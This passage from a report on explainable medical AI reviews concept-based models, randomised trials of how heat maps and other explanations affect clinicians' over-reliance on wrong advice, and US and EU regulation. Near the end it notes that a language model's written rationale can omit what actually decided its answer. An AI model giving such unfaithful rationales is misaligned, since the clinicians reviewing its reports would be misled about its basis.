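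The concepts can still leak, as in a concept bottleneck model. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. They therefore add conditions on how well the names fit the concepts and how much of the output the concepts account for. Steerling's library has more than 33,000 concepts. A trained AI annotator labelled the text with them, and the experiment with coloured shapes showed that labels from an AI model can be systematically wrong.

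Interpretability seems to lower performance only modestly. The concept step accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of that difference in training, it is unclear how much of any gap in scores is due to interpretability. More controlled experiments found a small loss in performance that did not grow with model size.

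Steerling-8B is a general-purpose model trained on web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. Madsen and colleagues present it as a general method, and their main results include no clinical task. Before using such a model, a hospital would need evidence that its concepts cover clinical findings accurately.

Steerling's written rationales would still be generated text, so a statement that a high creatinine led it to diagnose kidney failure could be as wrong as the same statement from any other model. But an auditor could hide the creatinine value, measure how far the score for kidney failure fell, and be more confident that the drop wasn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar gap in the text.

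## Randomised tests of what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Faithfulness tests involve only a model and its explanation, so they cannot show how clinicians use the explanation. The main worry is over-reliance, where clinicians accept wrong AI advice.

Over-reliance can be severe even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. If explanations exposed the bad reasoning behind wrong advice, they should reduce these drops in accuracy.

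### A biased model with an obvious heat map

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how explanations affect clinicians' decisions in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, along with laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible.

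The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to The Hospitalist, all the clinicians began with two cases without AI, then had six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that three of the AI cases used a sound model and three used a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

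Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map | Difference made by the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

The researchers concluded that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm from the biased models. Neither The Hospitalist nor Miliard gives a confidence interval for the differences in the last column, so these figures alone cannot rule out a somewhat larger benefit. Even if the 2.2 points were a real effect, clinicians who saw the heat maps still did much worse with a biased model than with no AI. Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

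### Why the heat maps gave no warning

The researchers made the heat maps for the biased models easy to recognise as wrong. The maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness, such as those showing low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes her as saying that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For example, a doctor has to know that colour over bone on a heat map means the model relied on bone, and then conclude that its pneumonia prediction should be disregarded. The participants were not radiologists, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand such maps better.

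Expertise may not be enough, however. In their review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. People had designed those explanations by hand, so the result does not depend on flaws in Grad-CAM or any other method. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the AI's advice was unsafe. Some of Jabbour's participants may not have examined the maps closely.

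Clinicians also have a good reason to ignore a badly placed heat map. Saporta and colleagues found that reasonably accurate classifiers often produce such maps, so a clinician who treated every one as a warning would reject a lot of good advice.

### What a trial has to hold constant

Researchers can attribute better decisions to an explanation only if every group in the trial receives the same predictions. Otherwise, one group may do better because its AI was more accurate. The trial also needs a group that sees the predictions without explanations, which the EEG user study lacked. Some of the predictions must be wrong, and the researchers must separately count how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice.

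Average accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance on AI. In an invented trial, clinicians make yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients, and the AI diagnoses 80 of them correctly.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Correct diagnoses | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 5 = 77 |

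The explanation raises accuracy by 7 points but makes clinicians worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice is 15 points with the explanation, compared with 25 without it. They do better overall because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

This matters if the AI performs worse at another hospital. If *r* is the share of predictions that are right, *a* the acceptance of right advice and *b* the acceptance of wrong advice, the clinicians' accuracy is

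$$A = r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

With *r* at 0.5 and the same acceptance rates, accuracy is 62.5% without the explanation and 57.5% with it. In this example, the explanation improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than 62.5% of the time.

Two additions would make such a trial more informative. Clinicians could record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which would distinguish those it swayed from those who would have made the same mistake anyway. Another group could receive meaningless explanations. If these raised acceptance as much as real ones did, the content of the explanations would not be responsible for the increase. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin doses but shuffled the reasons given for them, without telling the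 doctors.

### Melanoma explained in dermatologists' terms

Trials of unfamiliar heat maps may not show what a better explanation could do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains its diagnoses with criteria dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system scores each criterion and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs. The display names and outlines each sign the system found.

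The diagnosis follows from the named signs, as in a concept bottleneck model, so this part of the explanation is interpretable by design. The outlines are post-hoc and come from Grad-CAM. Chanda and colleagues combined the two because a highlighted area alone doesn't show the dermatologist what mattered within it. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will tend to assume the AI used it, which makes confirmation bias more likely.

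In the study, 116 clinicians classified images as melanoma or harmless moles in three phases. They worked without AI, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% (63.8–68.7) | 72.3% (70.2–74.3) | 73.2% (71.0–75.3) |
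| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% (75.0–79.2) | 79.5% (77.1–81.2) |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% (57.0–69.1) | 67.9% (61.9–73.7) |

The AI's diagnoses raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by about six points. Adding explanations raised it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant. However, the explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%, and both increases were statistically significant.

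The clinicians also agreed with the AI more often when they saw its explanations. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the study doesn't establish that the explanations increased over-reliance, though the data are compatible with an increase of ten points. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so practice could also have contributed to the changes.

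A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant gain. In a test with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. That is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists who read all 16 images.

Other experiments also show that clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses with various kinds of advice. Adding a list of important features to the AI's recommendation did not increase the recommendation's influence, and doctors' ratings of the list's usefulness did not correlate with whether it influenced them. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians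 Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports that more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions had no significant effect on trust. Ud Din and colleagues add that the more detailed explanations in this experiment with 28 clinicians lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version.

### A scorecard against a list of features

No randomised or crossover trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a by-design explanation with a heat map for the same predictions. The closest match is *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* by Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), which used a list of features instead of a heat map. The researchers asked 87 optometrists whether patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needed to see a specialist within three months, within three to twelve months, or not at present.

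The by-design explanation was a scorecard that anyone could add up. One patient started with 470 points and lost 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 for five risk factors. The total of 342 was below the cut-off of 395, so the scorecard recommended an urgent referral. The post-hoc explanation was for a neural network and listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, but not the values. A third version showed only the network's recommendation.

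The researchers used only cases where the scorecard and the network gave the same recommendation. Each optometrist judged five patients without AI and then five with each version, in random order. One recommendation in every five was wrong.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Three features | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Right advice accepted | – | about 71% | about 75% | about 78% |
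| Wrong advice accepted | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |

The figures for right advice were calculated from the published rates of overall agreement and agreement with wrong advice. The three AI versions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The optometrists accepted wrong advice significantly more often with the feature list than with the recommendation alone, and their rate with the scorecard did not differ significantly from either.

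In all three versions, the optometrists accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. This may partly reflect the choice of cases. Three of the four wrong recommendations exaggerated the urgency, and optometrists working without AI often did the same, so some may have agreed with the AI's mistakes because they would have made them anyway. The over-reliance figures are also imprecise, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per version.

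The trial is therefore only weak evidence that a by-design explanation is safer than a post-hoc one. The scorecard also showed much more information than the three feature names, so any advantage might come from the extra detail. More than half the optometrists preferred the scorecard, and only 2% preferred AI without an explanation. But choosing the scorecard would also mean choosing a different model, which was 71% accurate on a separate test set, compared with 77% for the network.

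### Prototypes for estimating a pregnancy's stage

The most detailed recent test of a by-design explanation is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), which compares showing clinicians the explanation with showing them the prediction alone. The researchers adapted ProtoPNet, the prototype network that compares parts of images, to estimate gestational age from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor in training judged 65 images in each of three stages, first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with its prototypes and heat maps as well.

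The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, but the second fall was not significant. Six participants did better with the explanation than with the estimate alone, and four did worse. Those who found the explanation helpful tended to improve more, whereas the intensive-care doctors' opinions did not correlate with the effect. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

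Nicolson and colleagues could measure over-reliance directly because they had recorded each person's unaided estimate. They counted a case as over-reliance if someone moved towards the model's estimate when their own had been at least as accurate. They also calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{e_1 - m}$$

Here *e*₁ is the person's first estimate, *e*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's. Suppose a fetus is 29 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 28 weeks, and the model estimates 33. If the sonographer then revises the estimate to 30, the weight of advice is (28 − 30)/(28 − 33), or 0.4. This counts as over-reliance because the sonographer's first estimate was closer to the true age than the model's.

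The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, not a significant change. Trust did not change significantly either, though confidence rose slightly. Ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and the explanation always came last. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye.

### Text, heat maps and right or wrong advice

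*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the best-designed comparison of post-hoc heat maps with written explanations. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judged chest X-rays with AI suggestions. Each participant had 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in an order that varied between participants. The same classifier made all the suggestions, and 30% of them were wrong.

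Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked the text best, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

Three radiologists had also rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is different from how faithful it was. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was relatively correct, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. Making written explanations more medically accurate could therefore increase over-reliance unless the diagnoses improve too.

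Heat maps worked better as a warning in this study than in Jabbour's, because poorly rated maps helped participants recognise wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues' experiment on lung lesions also supports using them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that heat maps can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones even if they don't reliably reveal a shortcut. This could explain why the results differ, but so could differences in the studies' participants, tasks and maps.

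### Which explanations look most promising

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images and judged that examples and named concepts support decisions better than heat maps do. The evidence for this ranking is weak. The review's strongest study of examples had 118 non-expert participants, and its reported results concern understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than diagnoses. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and only six explicitly tested safety, with mixed results.

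However, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy improved more with local explanations based on image features than with explanations based on prototypes. The participants were mostly unaware that the type of explanation had affected how much they relied on the AI.

How software presents its advice may matter as much as what the explanation contains. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in the same paper, people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and review the case. Ud Din and colleagues describe a medical version that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a test with only ten clinicians, it improved accuracy and brought their trust closer in line with whether the AI was correct.

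Results from surveys and reader studies may not carry over to ordinary work. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

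## What US and EU rules require of clinical decision support

US law gives developers a reason to provide explanations, although trials have found their benefits to be small and inconsistent. Some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device, and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in 2016, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers. It published the document on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

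### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

Software has to meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
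4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Most of the models in the earlier sections fail the first condition. The FDA counts software as a device if it highlights abnormalities in an image or uses an abnormality's size and shape to rank possible diagnoses. ECG waveforms are patterns under the guidance, and EEG recordings almost certainly are too. A commercial version of the chest X-ray, breast MRI, knee or EEG models would therefore be a device, even if it explained its output with heat maps, prototypes or named findings.

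A radiologist's written findings, however, count as medical information. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns those findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews the summary. Software that extracts the findings from the image itself stays under FDA oversight. The final step of a concept bottleneck model might therefore avoid regulation if a radiologist supplied the findings, but not if an image network did. This distinction makes some sense, because the image network is the part a clinician cannot review.

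Risk scores have trouble meeting the third condition. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic output fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules.

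One of its examples is a score that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA's Faruq and Deoras confirm in their March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that this score fails only the third condition. The law does not exempt it, so its developer depends on a policy that the agency can change. A version that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours also fails the fourth condition and remains under oversight.

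### What counts as the basis for a recommendation

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- the intended use, the intended professional users and the intended patients
- the required inputs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
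- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

This applies however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Much of the list concerns whether the software is medically accurate rather than how it computed a particular patient's result. A developer could meet most of it with a good validation study and a clear description of the training data.

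Explanations of individual results play a smaller role in the guidance. The FDA writes that professionals will more easily understand the basis for a recommendation if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, from the insurer Medmarc, describes the 2026 version as more lenient towards machine learning. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected labels to describe the algorithm's logic. It now accepts a description of the general approach and mentions the logic only as an example of what that description could include.

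The clearest example of too little information is a hypothetical program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its label gives its purpose, users and performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the professional cannot tell which information the program uses, cannot judge whether the results apply to other patients, and has no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

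Professionals also need time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA considers software for urgent decisions a device. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the agency's only evidence is an aerospace article from 2004. Better evidence now exists, including Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study also followed biased predictions while answering an online survey, not treating an emergency, so giving people time to review a recommendation does not ensure that they review it well.

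### Applying the test to three kinds of software

The table applies the fourth condition to three programs that use only a patient's written record. Its entries are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions.

| Software | What the professional can review | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Additive risk score | Every term and how it changed the score | Whether a term reflects the disease or its treatment |
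| Black box with SHAP | The inputs that received the most credit | How the model combines them |
| Language model with a written rationale | The guideline and the patient data it cites | Whether they influenced the answer |

An additive score comes closest to showing how the logic applied to the patient. The description of the data also matters, because a doctor who knew that the pneumonia model was trained only on hospital inpatients would have reason to question its asthma curve.

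The pneumonia score might still be a device. It produces a single risk of death, so it would depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion, and doctors would use it to decide on admission the same day. In its closest examples, the FDA would not enforce its requirements for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would for one that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate care. If the agency considered admission for pneumonia time-critical, a complete list of the score's terms would not help the developer avoid those requirements.

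A black box trained on the same inputs would have the same difficulty with urgency. Adding SHAP would supply the key variables that the mammogram program lacked, which may be enough for a less urgent use. But as the example of the two drugs showed, a professional who received only the SHAP values would not know the model's logic.

The language model is the hardest case. Suppose it reads a patient's notes, suggests treatments, and gives a rationale that cites a guideline and two laboratory results. A clinician can confirm that the guideline and results exist, but the planted-hint test showed that a rationale can leave out what decided the answer. A developer could state that the input is the whole record, but the FDA's objection to the mammogram program suggests this is too vague.

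None of this requires evidence that explanations are faithful. A list of key variables is useful only if those variables influenced the recommendation, so the guidance depends on the list being accurate. But the FDA does not recommend testing this, for example by changing an input to see whether the output changes. It mentions usability testing, which would show whether professionals understand the display, but a plausible, unfaithful explanation could pass such a test.

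### What happens to software that is a device

A reviewable basis is a condition for *avoiding* FDA regulation. Developers whose software doesn't meet that condition mainly have to show that the software works. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. Most entered the market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already on sale.

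The FDA's plans for generative AI, which includes language models, also centre on performance. On 18 August 2026 the agency announced a discussion paper that proposes assessing such devices somewhat like doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, lists the ten proposed areas of testing, which include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and giving stable answers when someone rewords a question. None of the ten covers whether a written rationale matches how the model reached its answer. The closest is communication, which includes automation bias.

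The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open which generative functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device, but Innolitics describes one narrow function, from the company UpDoc, that the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's function uses a language model for the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, which makes them easier to check than a rationale would.

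### A proposed way to assess explanations of medical images

Some FDA scientists have proposed tests for explanations themselves. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out a framework for medical imaging. All four authors work at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which regulates medical devices, but they state that the article does not represent the agency's views or policy. They propose a scorecard with four criteria, which developers would test in this order:

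| Criterion | What it measures | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Change the radiation dose and compare the heat maps |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what an expert would mark | Measure its overlap with the lesion |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation matches the model's computation | Randomise the model's weights or remove the marked area |
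| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps someone do the task | Compare clinicians' work with and without it |

Fidelity here means faithfulness. The scorecard would also describe the explanation method, its intended users and the conditions in which it fails.

To illustrate the framework, the team used 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because they had created the lesions, they knew where each one was. They could also vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients. They applied two heat-map methods to a network that detects lesions. Eigen CAM builds its map from the main patterns in the network's feature maps, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures how the prediction changes.

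The heat maps changed noticeably with dose and rotation, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The team did not test usefulness, which requires clinicians.

Separating plausibility from fidelity improves on studies that treat overlap with a lesion as validation, but the order of the tests undermines this improvement. Lago and colleagues suggest that an explanation should pass the first three criteria before clinicians evaluate it, to save clinicians' time. A heat map that correctly showed a model relying on a hospital's text marker would fail on plausibility, so a developer might discard it as a bad explanation when the fault was in the model. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, of a map that marks patient information in the background, and recommend assessing the two criteria independently. A low plausibility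 score should therefore lead to a fidelity test rather than end the assessment.

One of their illustrations of fidelity is also doubtful. When they removed the area that a heat map marked most strongly, the map changed a great deal but the network's prediction stayed the same. They take the change in the map as a sign of higher fidelity, but in an ordinary removal test the unchanged prediction would count against the map.

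The framework has no pass marks, so developers would have to choose and justify their own for each task. A completed scorecard could therefore reveal an explanation's weaknesses without preventing the software's sale.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from the US exemption. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, instead of offering a way out of regulation to software with a reviewable basis. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

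- **Article 13, on transparency,** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.
- **Article 14, on human oversight,** requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.
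- **Article 86, on the right to an explanation,** lets people ask for the main elements of certain decisions that significantly affect them, and for the part AI had in making them.

The Act does not prescribe heat maps, SHAP or any other method, as Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. It does not prescribe a faithfulness test either. A hospital could argue that a misleading heat map prevents users from interpreting a system's output "correctly", which would make faithfulness matter indirectly. But the words "where applicable" suggest that a provider could comply without explaining individual results, if the instructions described the output and its limits well enough.

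The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and a few healthcare uses such as emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is high-risk instead because it is a medical device that needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU device law. A patient whose X-ray such software misread would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86. Where the article applies, the hospital has to explain its decision and the software's role in it, which is not the same as explaining the network's computation.

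Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how much effect the right it grants can have before December 2027.

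A system already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an X-ray classifier put on the market in 2027 for years without the protections of Articles 13 and 14, although device law would still apply.

The amendment also reduces duplication with device law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that some of the Act's requirements will not apply where device law already protects health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. Until it does, developers cannot be sure how much the Act's transparency rules will add to what device law already requires.

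### Transparency rules for US health records

A separate US rule, known as HTI-1, covers the software that hospitals use for patient records. The health department finalised it in December 2023. From January 2025 it required developers of certified record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including the tool's purpose, inputs, training data, tests on outside data, and measures of accuracy and fairness. People often compare this information to a nutrition label or call it a model card.

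In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health software. The requirements have given hospitals some of the information that the FDA considers part of a recommendation's basis. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for that information in its contract or rely on what the vendor chose to publish. The requirements never covered explanations of individual predictions, so removing them would not affect heat maps or SHAP.

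### Requiring interpretable models or relying on validation

None of these rules goes as far as Rudin's proposal to bar some black boxes from high-stakes decisions. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision, and that thorough testing of the model, including on data from other hospitals, protects patients better.

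Ghassemi and colleagues mainly argue that a person still has to work out what an explanation means, and tends to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves. They do think explanations are useful for finding faults in a model, which fits the COVID-19 audits.

The two sides agree that clinicians should not rely on post-hoc explanations for individual patients, but they disagree about what should replace them. The answer depends largely on the type of data. With tables of measurements, the additive models for pneumonia and emergency admissions were about as accurate as black boxes, so requiring such models would reduce accuracy little. With images, the loss of accuracy varies. Using named findings did not make Koh and colleagues' knee model less accurate, but it made Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule network somewhat less accurate.

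The objection about interpretation also partly applies to readable models, because the score for a named finding can include leaked information. In the glaucoma trial, optometrists accepted most of the wrong advice even when they had a scorecard they could add up themselves.

Validation can miss problems. More tests on hospital inpatients, for example, would not have exposed the asthma problem. Validation also protects patients only if someone does it properly and publishes the results, and Lin and colleagues found large gaps in the public reports on FDA-cleared devices. A rule that relied on validation would first have to require the missing information to be published.

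Rudin's milder proposal is that sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are. A hospital could then decide whether the difference in accuracy justified using a black box. The case for this seems strong when software uses ordinary measurements. For images, a general requirement to "explain" would probably produce more heat maps, since they are the easiest explanation to add to a finished network. Regulators would learn more from tests at other hospitals and from deliberate attempts to find the network's shortcuts, such as swapping text markers on the images.

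According to Covington, the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about generative AI products before they go on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study anticipated, but it would detect a mistake like the asthma rule only after patients had been harmed.
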